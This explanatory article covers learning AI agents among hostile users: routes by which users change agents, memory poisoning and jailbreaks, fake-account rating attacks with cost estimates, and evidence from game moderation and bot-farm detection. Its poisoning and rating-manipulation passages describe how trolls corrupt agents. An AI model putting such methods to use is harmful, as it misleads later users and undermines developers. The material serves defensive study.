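# Learning AI agents among hostile users in open online worlds

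## How users change an AI agent after release

A learning agent is an AI system whose interactions with users affect its later behaviour. Examples include a chatbot that retrains on its own conversations, a game character that keeps notes on the players it meets, and a coding assistant whose maker adjusts it every few hours based on how programmers react to its suggestions. Most users are helpers, who give sincere messages and ratings, but some are trolls, who give abuse or deliberate falsehoods. Because the agent learns from both groups, a troll can change how it behaves towards later users. The best-known case is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users turned abusive in 2016.

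The language models inside these systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength, and the weights determine how the model responds. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first and largest stage of training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Shorter rounds of training, called fine-tuning, then adapt the model to a purpose. After release, the weights normally stay the same until the company brings out a new version.

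### Frozen models and changing agents

A frozen model's weights do not change while it is in service. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) point out in *Learning on the Job* that if an agent built on such a model works out a difficult request today, it has to work it out again when the same request comes in tomorrow. They explain that companies accept this because changing the weights takes training infrastructure and can erase older skills, and every update needs a new round of evaluation and safety checks.

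A learning agent follows a simple rule instead:

**new state = update(old state, data from users)**

The state is what the system carries over from one conversation to the next, in practice its weights and saved memory. The data can be messages, ratings, or behaviour, such as deleting code the agent has just written. If the model is frozen and has no memory, the update leaves the state unchanged whatever users do. A learning agent applies the update repeatedly, each time starting from the state the last update produced, so a mistake made in one round carries into the next.

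*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) measured how fast such mistakes can build up. A small model worked through 30 tasks a day for a simulated user who was not trying to mislead it, and each night it trained on the attempts that an automatic judge had accepted as successes. One version of the judge read the user's reactions and mistook polite thanks for approval. Three of the five runs with this judge collapsed after the first night of training. Across 97 two-week runs, models trained on a larger share of failed attempts tended to end up worse (a rank correlation of −0.81).

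An agent can still change after its weights are frozen. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) write a model's behaviour as π_θ(· | c), the probabilities of its possible outputs given its weights θ and the context c, which is the text the model works from as it writes. Experience can affect later behaviour through θ or through c. Saved memory works through c, since the system fetches old notes and places them in the context. In their experiments, a model with nine billion parameters (roughly, weights) attempted 109 tasks in four settings, including a code repository and a database. Replaying its earlier attempts in the context raised its average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4% without training, and training the weights as well raised it to 51.6%. The experience came from sources such as test results, not users, but the comparison gives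 some idea of how much experience can change behaviour through text alone.

Learning differs from working hard on one answer because it has a lasting influence on the agent. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model may use a great deal of computation on a query and come out unchanged, and says that learning starts when the system writes something back. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that a correction held only in the context stops helping once it is gone. Hou and colleagues rank the places where an influence can be stored. Weights are the hardest to change and retain influences most reliably. Memory is easy to write, and people can read and edit it. Context is the quickest to use and the first to vanish. These differences matter when a developer has to clean up after a troll, because a false note in memory can be found and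 deleted, while removing one user's lie from the weights usually means going back to an older version or training again without it.

### The routes from users to the agent

The most direct method is for the developer to train the model to imitate what users typed. This suits systems in which both sides talk alike, such as the text game LIGHT, where people and AI models play characters. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) observe in *BlenderBot 3* that it does not suit an assistant, because people who give an assistant orders do not want orders back.

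Preference tuning uses people's ratings and reactions to train a model, making highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. People can rate only a fraction of what a model writes, so developers often train a separate reward model to predict whether people would rate a response good or bad. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the main model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the main model's weights to earn higher scores. Because a reward model can score any text, false ratings that distort it may affect responses that no user has rated.

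Some methods do without ratings and use whatever the user says next. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, take each word fragment y_i of a reply and compare two probabilities, one with the user's follow-up message o in view and one without it:

A_i = log [ π_θ(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π_θ(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

Here x is the conversation so far and y_<i is the reply up to that point. If the follow-up makes a fragment less likely, A_i is negative and training permanently lowers that fragment's probability. In the paper's example, a user asks for a bare yes or no, gets a whole sentence, and complains; training then penalizes the words after "yes". A false complaint would go through the same calculation and do damage to the extent that it shifts the model's probabilities away from the original reply.

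Less often, an agent's weights change during a session. Hou and colleagues describe designs that store information from the earlier part of a long text in a small set of "fast weights". Mirtaheri and colleagues say that most such methods reset the weights afterwards, but in their own experiments they kept the changed weights for a whole series of tasks.

An agent can save notes without further training, so the main question is who shares them. In the system that Tablan and colleagues built, a lesson from one conversation becomes available to every agent connected to the store, across sessions, users and models. Mistral Large's success rate on a set of simulated banking tasks rose by about 22 percentage points when it could read notes made by a different model. The store screens new entries for malicious and worthless content, but a false note that got past the screening would also be available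 to every connected agent.

Finally, an agent may search the web or a social feed as it answers and put what it finds into its context. This is a borderline case of learning, because neither the agent's weights nor its memory need to change. What lasts is the user's post, which is on a page that the developer does not control.

The table gives the usual pattern for each route. Reach means how many other users meet the influence.

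| Route | Persistence | Reach | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying users' messages | Until a retraining without those messages, or a return to an older version | Every user of the retrained model | Until the next retraining: hours at the fastest, often far longer |
| Learning from ratings and reactions | Until a retraining without the false ratings, or a return to an older version | Every user of the retrained model; one user if each has a private copy | Until the next retraining: hours at the fastest, often far longer |
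| Adapting the weights within a session | Until the session ends, unless the developer keeps the changed weights | The people in that session | Until the next message or task |
| Saving notes to memory | Until someone deletes or replaces the note | One user if memory is private; all users if it is shared | Until the next reply, or the end of the conversation |
| Reading live public posts | As long as the post is online and the search finds it | Everyone whose question brings the post up | Until the search picks the post up |

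Designs within a row differ a good deal. Kongsilp's model changes its weights through nightly training, so a bad lesson takes effect the next morning, but the model runs on one person's device and serves only that person, so the lesson reaches nobody else. The lesson also may not last, because each night's training replays only the 150 most recent examples, and older lessons fade as new ones replace them.

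### Retraining in batches and updating live

"Continual learning" often means retraining a model in batches rather than changing it as people talk to it. When Meta described its chatbot BlenderBot 3 as an agent that "continually" learns, Shuster and colleagues added in a footnote that training would happen "in successive large batches" and that the model would not update online. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the coding company Cursor can release a retrained model every five hours using a method it calls real-time, but it still collects a batch of reactions, adjusts the weights and runs tests before users get the result.

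Updating an agent's weights during live use is mostly a research subject. The basic procedure of Kleine Buening and colleagues updates the weights after every user message, though their largest experiment used logged conversations. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) offers online learning as a service for agents already in use. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still described continuous learning from users as an emerging area.

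Waiting to train on collected data improves security because it gives a developer time to discard suspect messages and test the new version before anyone else uses it. With live updates, a troll's message takes effect before either check can happen. Developers face the same choice with memory, which an agent can write to instantly. Tablan and colleagues let their agent save lessons only after a conversation had ended and been judged, so that confident mistakes made partway through would not be stored.

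### Poisoning and jailbreaks

Jailbreaks and poisoning are easy to confuse because both can lead a chatbot to say something vile. A jailbreak gets forbidden output from a model without changing the model, while poisoning corrupts what an agent learns, so the fault remains after the attacker leaves. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes poisoning, in which an attacker inserts or alters some of the data during training, from attacks on a trained model in use.

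That division fits a frozen model well, but it fits a learning agent badly because anyone who uses an agent that trains on its conversations also supplies its training data. Attackers can also poison an agent through its memory, without any training. Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) tested five memory systems in *MemoryDojo* and found that, in all five, malicious instructions from one session could affect what the agent did in later ones. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that hostile outside text could get assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to save a made-up fact about their user. The assistants could then draw on that fact after the text was gone.

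Two questions sort the cases better than the stage does. Does the fault remain when the attacker leaves? And do other users meet it?

In an invented example, a language model writes the lines of a shopkeeper in an online fantasy game. A hostile player gets around the model's rules, and the shopkeeper swears at him. After he leaves, the next customer gets the usual greeting. The fault ended when the attacker left and nobody else encountered it, so this is a jailbreak, and a fairly harmless one. If the shop had been full, a dozen players would have read the swearing. The jailbreak would then have had some reach, but still no persistence.

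If the shopkeeper has a memory, the troll can tell it that members of a rival guild pay in forged coins, and the system may save this as a fact. The note remains after he logs off, which makes this poisoning. If the studio designed the memory to keep separate notes on each player, the lie comes up again only when the troll returns. If the memory keeps one set of notes for all players, the shopkeeper may turn away every member of that guild until someone deletes the note.

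A troll can do more damage by influencing the agent's weights. Suppose he uses many fake accounts to reward the shopkeeper for rudeness, and the studio trains on the ratings without noticing. After the next update, the shopkeeper is rude on every server, even to players who join long after the troll has lost interest. An attack counts as poisoning because its effect persists, but most of the damage comes from how many players it reaches.

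A jailbreak can also lead to poisoning later. If the studio logs the swearing and trains on its logs, the bad reply becomes an example for the model to imitate.

### Why developers accept the risk

A company could avoid most of this by paying people to talk to its model and training only on those conversations, but Shuster and colleagues argue against it. Paid workers produce data shaped by their instructions, which is unlikely to match what the public wants, particularly as that changes. Paid data is also expensive to collect in quantity. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue against relying on simulation, because a programmer is much harder to simulate than the programmer's computer, and training on real use removes the errors that simulation introduces.

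There is evidence that models can learn something useful from ordinary conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real, unrated conversations. One of them, Qwen3-8B, went from 49.3 to 51.9 on a test that compares its answers with those of another model, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. The gains were modest, and the smaller Qwen3-4B lost about a point on hard mathematics and coding questions while improving elsewhere. But the conversations were a by-product of normal use, and companies mostly throw such data away.

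Data that matches real use can still be bad. Shuster and colleagues warned that many members of the public will not bother to give useful feedback and that some will be hostile. Well-meaning users also mislead an agent when they cannot tell whether it has done what they asked. Kongsilp tested this with simulated customers who could see the conversation but not the records that the agent was supposed to change. Of the attempts that the model then learned from, 80% were failures for which the customer had thanked it.

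## Griefing in online worlds and what has reduced it

Game companies and forum owners dealt with hostile users for decades before anyone released a learning agent. Their records are the best evidence on who causes the trouble and which measures reduce it.

### What griefing is

Griefing means deliberately spoiling an online world for its other users. Players of Ultima Online, an early game in which thousands of people shared one world, were using the word by 2000. *Defining grief play in MMORPGs* (Foo and Koivisto, 2004), a study of large online role-playing games, defines grief play as play that disrupts another player's experience, usually on purpose. It includes a milder form called greed play, in which a player doesn't set out to disrupt anyone but is the only one who benefits. Someone who talks a computer-controlled shopkeeper into an absurd discount may be engaging in greed play, and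 a shopkeeper that learns from the deal is worse off whatever the player intended.

The definition of griefing depends on the world. Killing a stranger is normal in a combat game but an attack in a social one, and the space game Eve Online permits theft and scams. Common methods of griefing include blocking doorways, giving false information, and filing mass reports so that an automatic system bans an innocent player. False information and false reports matter most for a learning agent because it may act on them.

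Some griefers organize into groups. In *The 'White-eyed' Player Culture*, Lin and Sun found players of Taiwanese role-playing games who openly formed griefer guilds and rebelled against the rules. *Spectacular Interventions of Second Life* distinguishes grief play, a way of playing a game, from griefing, a disruptive culture with its own groups, whose members say they do it "for the lulz" (for laughs).

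Second Life is a virtual world with no set goals, where people build, trade and talk. Chesney, Coyne and colleagues (2009), in *Griefing in virtual worlds*, treat griefing there as a form of cyberbullying. In their focus groups, according to Times Higher Education, 95% of participants had experienced bullying at least once and 18% experienced it weekly or daily. People with a grievance may have been keener to attend, so these figures probably overstate how common bullying was. Participants said newcomers made easy targets because they didn't yet know how to stop an attack, and a newly released agent is in a similar position.

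### What griefers get from it

Yee's *Faces of Grief* used player surveys to compare griefers with achievers, the players who collect items and abilities. Yee argues that both want power, which achievers get over the game world and griefers get by dominating or tricking other people. Few griefers seem to feel bad about it. *Deception in video games* analyzed 80 posts from a forum thread about griefing and ten email interviews, and found that the griefers in the thread mostly viewed griefing positively or neutrally.

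If the reward of griefing is control over someone else, a target that reacts is more rewarding than one that doesn't. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) saw some sign of this in *Taming toxic talk*, a study in which chatbots talked to Reddit users who had posted toxic comments. About a fifth of the conversations contained hostility or trolling, including attempts to jailbreak the bot. The bots stayed calm, and the people trying to provoke them quickly got bored and gave up. The study did not include a bot that reacted more for comparison, so the calm may not be why they gave up.

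Those bots also couldn't learn. An agent that visibly changes gives a griefer what Yee describes, because each new bad habit is proof that he controls it. If the agent serves the public, other people see those habits too. No experiment has tested whether this draws more griefers, but the possibility is a reason for developers to delay updates and avoid showing users which message caused a change.

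### Habitual offenders and ordinary people

One view is that a few habitual offenders cause most of the trouble. Foote and colleagues write that a small share of users posts a large share of toxic content, and that most Reddit users never post any. But they also cite research showing that over two-thirds of the accounts that post extremely toxic comments do so only occasionally and otherwise talk in good faith.

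*Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017) tested whether circumstances could make ordinary people troll. The researchers paid 667 people to take a quiz and then comment on a political news article. Some got an easy quiz. Others got a hard one, on which they scored an average of 1.9 out of 15 and were then told that the average was eight. People who took the hard quiz reported feeling angrier and more tense on a mood questionnaire. The researchers also varied whether the first three comments under the article were civil or abusive. Two raters then judged each new comment without knowing which group its writer belonged to.

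When the quiz was easy and the comments were civil, 35% of the posts counted as trolling. A hard quiz or abusive comments alone raised this to just under 50%, and the two together raised it to 68%. The 35% is high partly because the raters counted irrelevant remarks as well as offensive ones and because everyone had to post something, so the differences between the groups are more informative than the levels.

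Cheng and colleagues studied 16.5 million comments that 865,248 users posted on CNN.com over about nine months. Readers had flagged 3.5% of the comments as abusive. People with no flagged comment in any earlier discussion wrote 26% of the flagged comments. Abuse also seemed to spread within a thread. Readers flagged 2% of fifth posts by newcomers to the thread when they had flagged none of the first four posts, and 49% when they had flagged all four. Some of that gap may come from subjects that make everybody angry, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared threads under the same article.

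The researchers also built a model to predict which comments readers would flag. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen flagged comment above a randomly chosen unflagged one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Information given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| The user's overall history of flagged comments | 0.66 |
| The previous posts in the discussion | 0.74 |
| Previous posts plus the user's recent history | 0.77 |
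| Everything | 0.78 |

The surrounding posts predicted abuse better than the person's record did. However, Cheng and colleagues excluded banned users, many of whom they considered clear trolls, from the analysis. This probably makes past record look less useful than it would be across the whole site. The 26% figure should also be read with caution, because every habitual offender has a first offence, and a banned user who returns under a new name looks like a first offender again.

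Research on games also suggests that toxic behaviour is contagious. Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez (2025), in *How do the effects of toxicity in competitive online video games vary*, found that exposure to toxic behaviour in the shooting game Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III made players more likely to be toxic themselves in the same match. Qian, Angst and Son (2025), in *GG or Rage Quit?*, followed 1,358 players of the team game Dota 2 and found that toxicity spread from both teammates and opponents into later matches. *Linguistic Analysis of Toxic Behavior in an Online Video Game* (2014) found that toxic players in the team game League of Legends chatted less than other players early in a match and more later on.

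Both views are partly right, and they lead to different ways of judging users. An account's record can identify someone who offends every week, but it can't catch a first offence, and a strict system would discard years of useful messages because of one bad evening. For occasional offenders, judging each message in the context of its conversation makes more sense. Cheng's results concern outbursts, so they don't show that a bad mood leads ordinary people to spend weeks feeding an agent false ratings. That takes planning and is more likely to be the work of committed griefers.

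### Player reports and juries

League of Legends asked players to report bad behaviour and had neutral players judge the cases. *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (2015), a study by researchers outside the game's company, analyzed a few million of these reports. Players reported surprisingly little, but they reported significantly more when explicitly asked to. The judges often disagreed with the people who had experienced the behaviour, and players treated allies and opponents differently when reporting.

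These findings come from comparing reports with verdicts and do not cover what offenders did after a penalty. They support using juries to check accusations, but do not measure how much juries reduced abuse. They also matter for any agent that learns from ratings, because a player's report is a kind of rating, and an agent trained on raw reports would also learn from those motivated by grudges.

### Voice moderation in Call of Duty

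Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty, moderates the game's voice chat with ToxMod, software made by Modulate. ToxMod scans live speech for signs of abuse, examines suspicious clips more closely and sends likely violations to Activision. According to Call of Duty (2024), only one in five users reported the disruptive behaviour that the system detected.

The best evidence for the effect of ToxMod, Modulate's AI voice moderation system, is a 2023 trial in Call of Duty. Modulate's *The Impact of AI Voice Moderation on the Call of Duty Player* describes a treatment group and a control group among English-speaking players in North America. *Hearing the Problem* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2025), a case study for New York University, reports that exposure to toxic speech was 25% to 33% lower during the two-month trial, and that player retention was 28% higher where ToxMod was moderating. These results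 come from Modulate and Activision. The case study doesn't explain how the companies chose the two groups, and ToxMod itself measured the abuse.

Modulate also found that first-time offenders committed about half of the voice offences in the treatment group. This figure probably overstates how many offenders were ordinary players having a bad day, because nearly everyone has a clean record when voice monitoring has just begun. New accounts don't explain the figure, though, because only about 10% of first-offence warnings went to new or returning players.

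After the trial, Activision extended voice moderation to most of the world. Olaizola Rosenblat reports that exposure to severe abuse fell by about 50%, but she dates the fall to after this expansion in her main text and to the trial months in her summary. Later company figures are in Call of Duty's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (2024) and *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025).

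| Company report | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Call of Duty, January 2024 | 8% fewer repeat offenders | The previous month |
| Call of Duty, October 2024 | 43% less exposure to disruptive voice chat | January 2024 |
| Call of Duty, October 2024 | 67% fewer repeat voice offenders in two games | Before stricter enforcement in June 2024 |
| Call of Duty, November 2025 | Repeat-offence rates down 43% in Black Ops 6 and 38% in Warzone | December 2024 |

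All of these are before-and-after comparisons with no control group, so a new game, a change in the penalties or the departure of some players could also have changed the numbers. In October 2024 Activision also reported that 80% of punished voice-chat offenders had not reoffended, but many of them might not have reoffended even without punishment. On CNN.com, for example, when people with clean records had a comment flagged, readers flagged only 4.6% of their next comments in a different discussion. Activision's figures are consistent with a real improvement, but only the trial gives a usable estimate of its size.

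### Closing abusive communities

For bans, the evidence comes from independent researchers. Reddit consists of separate forums called subreddits, and in 2015 it closed several for harassment. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, studied two of them, one devoted to mocking fat people and the other to racism. They matched the members with similar users elsewhere on Reddit and compared how each group changed:

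**effect of the ban = change among members − change among similar non-members**

Subtracting the second change removes trends that affected the whole site. More members than expected stopped using Reddit, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. Hate speech did not rise significantly in the forums they moved to. The main weakness is that the study counted words typical of the closed forums, so a member who switched to different insults would have appeared to improve. The researchers also note that some of the behaviour may have moved to other websites.

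Reddit closed about 2,000 more subreddits in 2020, and this time the effect was much smaller. Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, followed 16,828 regular users of the 15 most popular closed forums for seven months before and after the closures, along with a similar number of users from forums that stayed open. Of the affected users, 15.6% left Reddit, against about 2% of the comparison group. Those who stayed became 4.1% less toxic on average, but 5% of users became over 70% more toxic. These users were not especially active and attracted little engagement, which limited the harm.

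The 80% figure counts particular hateful words, which people may stop using when they lose the forum where everyone used them, while the 4.1% figure scores the general tone of everything they write. A developer training on Reddit comments would have benefited more from users leaving and forums closing than from any change in attitude among the users who stayed.

### Talking to offenders

In the strongest experiment of this group, Foote and colleagues tried persuasion. They worked with the moderators of seven large subreddits to invite people who had posted a comment that moderators removed and a classifier rated toxic. They randomly assigned 893 volunteers to a control group or to one of five chatbots. Some bots told stories or explained the community's rules, while others asked people to reflect on their online behavior.

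Many conversations went well. About a fifth included some self-reflection, and the share rose to a third in the second wave, when the bots were less confrontational. But over the following month, participants did not differ significantly from the control group on any measure, including the toxicity of their later comments and whether moderators removed another one. People with a more toxic history were more likely to have a hostile conversation, so the good conversations may have been mainly with people who seldom offended. Only 12% of the people invited took part, and committed griefers may have been the least likely to accept.

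The bots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than current models, and the typical conversation had only three messages from each side, so a better bot might do more. For now, the evidence is stronger for stepping in before someone posts. Cima and colleagues describe a controlled test on Twitter in which a warning shown before a toxic post generally reduced such posts, although it made a small fraction of users more toxic.

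### A server with almost no rules

The Minecraft server 2b2t shows what a world can look like without moderation. Minecraft is a game about building with blocks, and since December 2010 the operators of 2b2t have let players destroy, steal and cheat almost as they please. More than a million people have joined. Longtime players surround the arrival area with lava pits and other traps, and they lie to newcomers to lure them into further traps. A common rule among players is to trust nobody. The chat has long been full of slurs, threats and spam.

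In one episode that comes close to poisoning, griefers used a developers' update to change the system in their favour. In 2018 a group of players found a bug that let them crash the server, and they used it repeatedly to pressure the developers of the server software into fixing it. The fix contained a flaw that revealed where other players were. For about three years, until the operator blocked the method in 2021, the group secretly tracked people across the map. They found some 15,000 bases, and allied raiders looted many of them and made up stories to hide how they had done it.

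We can't judge from 2b2t how much moderation reduces abuse, because the server attracts people who want a lawless world. Even there, players cooperate during an annual April Fools' event. In December 2025 the server banned hateful content and began filtering its chat. An agent that learned from the chat before then would have picked up slurs and a good deal of false information about where it was safe to go.

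### What moderation does for a learning agent

Moderation changes the mix of messages that an agent learns from. Suppose a share h of messages is hostile and moderation removes a fraction r of them while leaving all the sincere ones. The new hostile share is:

**h′ = h(1 − r) / (1 − hr)**

If 10% of messages are hostile and moderation removes a third of those, the hostile share falls to about 7%. Since abuse encourages more abuse, the drop could be larger. But a message that moderators hide from players may still be in the company's logs, and the agent will learn from it unless the developer removes it there too. Muting someone in public chat also doesn't protect the agent if he can still talk to it in private.

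The systems described above mainly detect abusive language, so they can miss a polite lie. For example, a player could calmly tell the shopkeeper that a rival guild paid in forged coins, and ToxMod would have no abusive language to detect.

Moderation also leaves a record of warnings, reports and penalties for each account, which a developer can use to decide how much to trust that account's messages. The record has gaps, because players report so little, and it can include false accusations. It is also tied to an account rather than a person, so a griefer who opens a new account has the same clean record as a sincere newcomer. LinuxInsider reported that griefers in Second Life could open new accounts as fast as the company deleted the old ones.

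## Bot farms in online games and what has reduced them

A bot farm is a group of automated game accounts that someone runs for profit, and replacing lost accounts is a routine business cost. Farms fill a game's records with automated play. They also show how cheaply one party can maintain thousands of accounts, as someone would need to do to rig an agent's ratings.

### How gold farming works

Gold farming means gathering a game's money and items to sell to other players for real money. *Current Analysis and Future Research Agenda on "Gold Farming"* (Heeks, 2008), the main early study, estimated that the trade employed hundreds of thousands of people in developing countries, mainly in China, and earned hundreds of millions of dollars a year. GamesIndustry.biz's *Gold farming worth $500m* gives the figures as 400,000 workers earning an average of $145 a month, and a trade worth up to $500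 million. These figures can only be rough, because those wages would total nearly $700 million a year, more than the trade's estimated worth.

Farms have since come to rely largely on bots, programs that play without a person. The trade usually runs like this:

1. The farmer gets accounts in bulk and sets a bot program to play on each one, often several to a machine.
2. The bots repeat whichever task earns the most.
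3. The bots pass what they gather to a collecting account.
4. A buyer pays outside the game, and one of the farmer's accounts hands over the goods inside it.

Lee, Woo and colleagues, in *You Are a Game Bot!* (2016), compared banned accounts with others in three Korean games, Lineage, Aion and Blade & Soul. Most of the banned accounts played for more than 130 hours a week, but they owned less than ordinary players because they sent their goods away as soon as they had a moderate amount. In Blade & Soul, they were concentrated in one type of character, which is good at hunting monsters but which people tend to find dull.

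The last step, the handover to a buyer, is hard to spot because a single handover looks just like a gift to a friend, as *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!* (2018) points out. Farmers also use go-betweens that look like ordinary players and that the game company has never punished. *Dark gold*, by Keegan, Ahmed and colleagues, analyzed such trading rings as clandestine networks. According to The Escapist's *Gold Farmers Mimic Behavior of Drug Dealers*, the researchers compared a gold-farming network in the game EverQuest II with a drug-trafficking ring and found that the two stayed in business in very similar ways.

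### When a bot account pays

An account makes money if it earns more than it cost before the company bans it:

**profit = (daily income × days before the ban) − cost of the account**

Daily income is the amount of goods gathered times their resale price. The dollar figures below are invented to show how the parts interact.

| Case | Daily income | Days before ban | Account cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
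| Starting point | $1.00 | 10 | $3 | $7.00 |
| Earlier bans | $1.00 | 2 | $3 | −$1.00 |
| Dearer accounts | $1.00 | 10 | $12 | −$2.00 |
| Resale price halves | $0.50 | 10 | $3 | $2.00 |
| Resale price halves, bans twice as fast | $0.50 | 5 | $3 | −$0.50 |
| Earlier bans, but scarcer goods sell for 65% more | $1.65 | 2 | $3 | $0.30 |

The last row may help explain why farms come back after a crackdown. When bans remove bots, the goods they gathered become scarce, so each surviving bot earns more. A company therefore has to ban faster than it did when bots were common, or also work on the other two terms.

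Suspending accounts early makes each usable one more expensive for bot farms. EVE Online's *Monthly Ban Report* (2026) describes bursts of hundreds or thousands of automatically created accounts, the vast majority of which the company suspends before they can enter the game. If an account costs 20 cents to create and 95% are suspended, each usable account costs $4.

Companies can also lower the resale price by penalizing buyers. EVE Online takes back the value of what a player bought, which often leaves the player with a negative balance. In September 2025, Jagex, which runs RuneScape and Old School RuneScape, changed how it treats buyers to curb demand (*Player Support*, 2025).

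The same arithmetic applies to fake accounts that rate an AI agent. Suppose someone wants 10,000 false ratings, and each account costs $3 and can give 20 ratings a day. If accounts last ten days, he needs 50 of them, which cost $150. If they last one day, he needs 500, which cost $1,500. But bans are less effective here than against bot farms. A banned bot stops earning, while a false rating that has already reached the training data keeps its effect until the developer removes it. A griefer who does this for fun also doesn't need to make a profit, so costs that would put a bot farmer out of business may not deter him.

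### Detecting bots

Lee and colleagues looked for repetition. They divided a week of each account's play into five-minute windows and counted how often each type of event occurred in every window. They then computed the cosine similarity between each list of counts and a list of ones, which boils the mix of activities in a window down to a single number. If σ is the standard deviation of those numbers, the account's self-similarity is:

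**H = 1 − σ/2**

A bot that does the same round of tasks all week has a σ near 0 and an H near 1. A player who fights, trades and wanders has a lower H. An idle character also has a high H, so the researchers added other measures, including play time and how often the character stored or gave away items.

To label accounts reliably for the test, at least two staff members watched each sampled character while invisible to it, and the researchers kept only the cases on which the watchers agreed. Self-similarity alone separated bots from people with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.96, depending on the game. The full set of measures raised the AUC to between 0.94 and 0.99. The company deployed the system in Lineage in February 2015 and banned more than 15,000 bot users.

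Farmers can make their bots look more human by making them less repetitive, but the bots then earn less each day. Lee and colleagues found that accounts with higher self-similarity, meaning more repetitive behavior, also tended to earn more, since the most profitable strategy is to find a good task and repeat it.

Other detectors track the movement of goods and money. *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!* maps who trades with whom to find communities of farmers, which are separate from the clusters that friends form. *Show Me Your Account* (2019) uses the record of an account's money, which a farmer can't avoid leaving even if his bots play just like people. Lee and colleagues thought trade networks were very effective for catching bots but didn't use them because their computing system could not easily handle the calculations at that scale.

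Bots in a farm also resemble one another. *NGUARD* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector at the Chinese company NetEase that uses this resemblance. One part is a neural network trained on the order and timing of events in accounts that staff had labelled as bots or people. The other part clusters similar accounts without using labels. People make up the largest clusters, and small, tight clusters around them are likely to be new kinds of bot. Staff can check these and add them to the training examples.

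Learned detectors can also pick up subtler habits. OECD's *AI System Targets Cheating in Honor of Kings, Bans 1.27 Million Accounts* (2026) describes one that examines attack timing and player movement to detect boosting, in which a player has someone else raise the account's rank. Its 1.27 million penalties since 2025 are therefore not a count of bots.

### The cost of false accusations

Two numbers describe how well a detector works. Precision is the share of accused accounts that really are bots, and recall is the share of bots that the detector catches. NGUARD's results on three kinds of game task were:

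| Task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Main story | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Daily tasks | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Group missions | 97.2% | 98.2% |

These figures look better than they would in a live game, because Tao and colleagues balanced their test data and bots are normally a small minority. If half the test accounts were bots, the main-story figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 1% of people. Among a million accounts of which 0.5% are bots, it would catch nearly all 5,000 bots but also flag about 9,600 people, so its precision would drop to roughly 34%. If 5% of the accounts were bots, precision would be about 84%.

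NetEase's staff choose how confident the detector must be before they suspend anyone. A stricter threshold wrongly suspends fewer players but misses more bots. *Identifying MMORPG Bots* illustrates this tradeoff with network traffic from the game Ragnarok Online. A cautious combination of tests accused no real players in the researchers' data, while another combination caught bots more aggressively.

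Jagex puts its rate of mistaken bans below 1% but doesn't say what the rate is a share of. If it is a share of the roughly 4.4 million bans in 2025, up to 44,000 accounts could have been banned by mistake. If it is a share of the 89,000 appeals Jagex handled from September, the number is under 900. Appeal counts exclude wrongly banned players who quit the game without appealing. PC Gamer's *Old School RuneScape players revolt* (2024) reported 38 successful appeals at a time when Jagex was banning 67,000 accounts a week.

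When Jagex does lift a ban, it is usually because a hijacker had been using the account. Hijacking is a problem for user-level trust, which means judging a message partly by the record of the account that sent it, because a bot may be running a stolen account with ten years of honest play.

A developer can be much less careful when choosing training data than when choosing whom to ban, because leaving an innocent player's logs out of a training run does him no harm he would notice. The bolder scheme therefore makes sense for training data, although a developer who always excludes repetitive players will end up with an agent that knows little about people who enjoy repetitive play.

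### Why companies delay bans

Delaying a ban hides what triggered it from the bot's maker, who could work this out from immediate bans by changing one thing at a time. In *Mod MMG on Myths and Misconceptions*, the then head of Jagex explains that the company detected bots within hours and banned them at random intervals a few days later. Some players had gone back to playing by hand by the time they were banned, and appealed because they believed Jagex had made a mistake.

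Companies also delay using new detection methods. In March 2026, EA was holding some back until the start of a new season, when it expected cheat makers to be busier.

The delay gives the farmer extra income. In the invented example above, an account costs $3 and earns $1 a day, so it breaks even on its third day. If the company detects the account at once but waits a week to act, the farmer makes a profit.

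Delaying bans is worse when an agent trains on the game's logs. If a company identifies 1,000 bots and waits five days to ban them, the bots, running day and night, would add 120,000 hours of play to the logs, as much as 12,000 people playing two hours a day. An agent retrained every five hours, as Cursor can do with its coding model, would be updated 24 times in those five days.

The company can avoid most of this by dropping the accounts from the training data on the day it detects them and banning them later. Farmers can't see the training data, so this doesn't reveal that they've been detected. An agent with live memory is a harder case, because if it suddenly stops remembering what an account tells it, the farmer may guess that the account has been detected.

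### What the bans have achieved

RuneScape has the longest public record. Jagex once restricted trade between players, and gold farming grew sharply when it brought back free trade and a lawless area called the Wilderness, according to Engadget's *RuneScape is losing the war on bots*. This is some evidence that the trade limits had been holding farms back, though they also stopped other players from trading freely.

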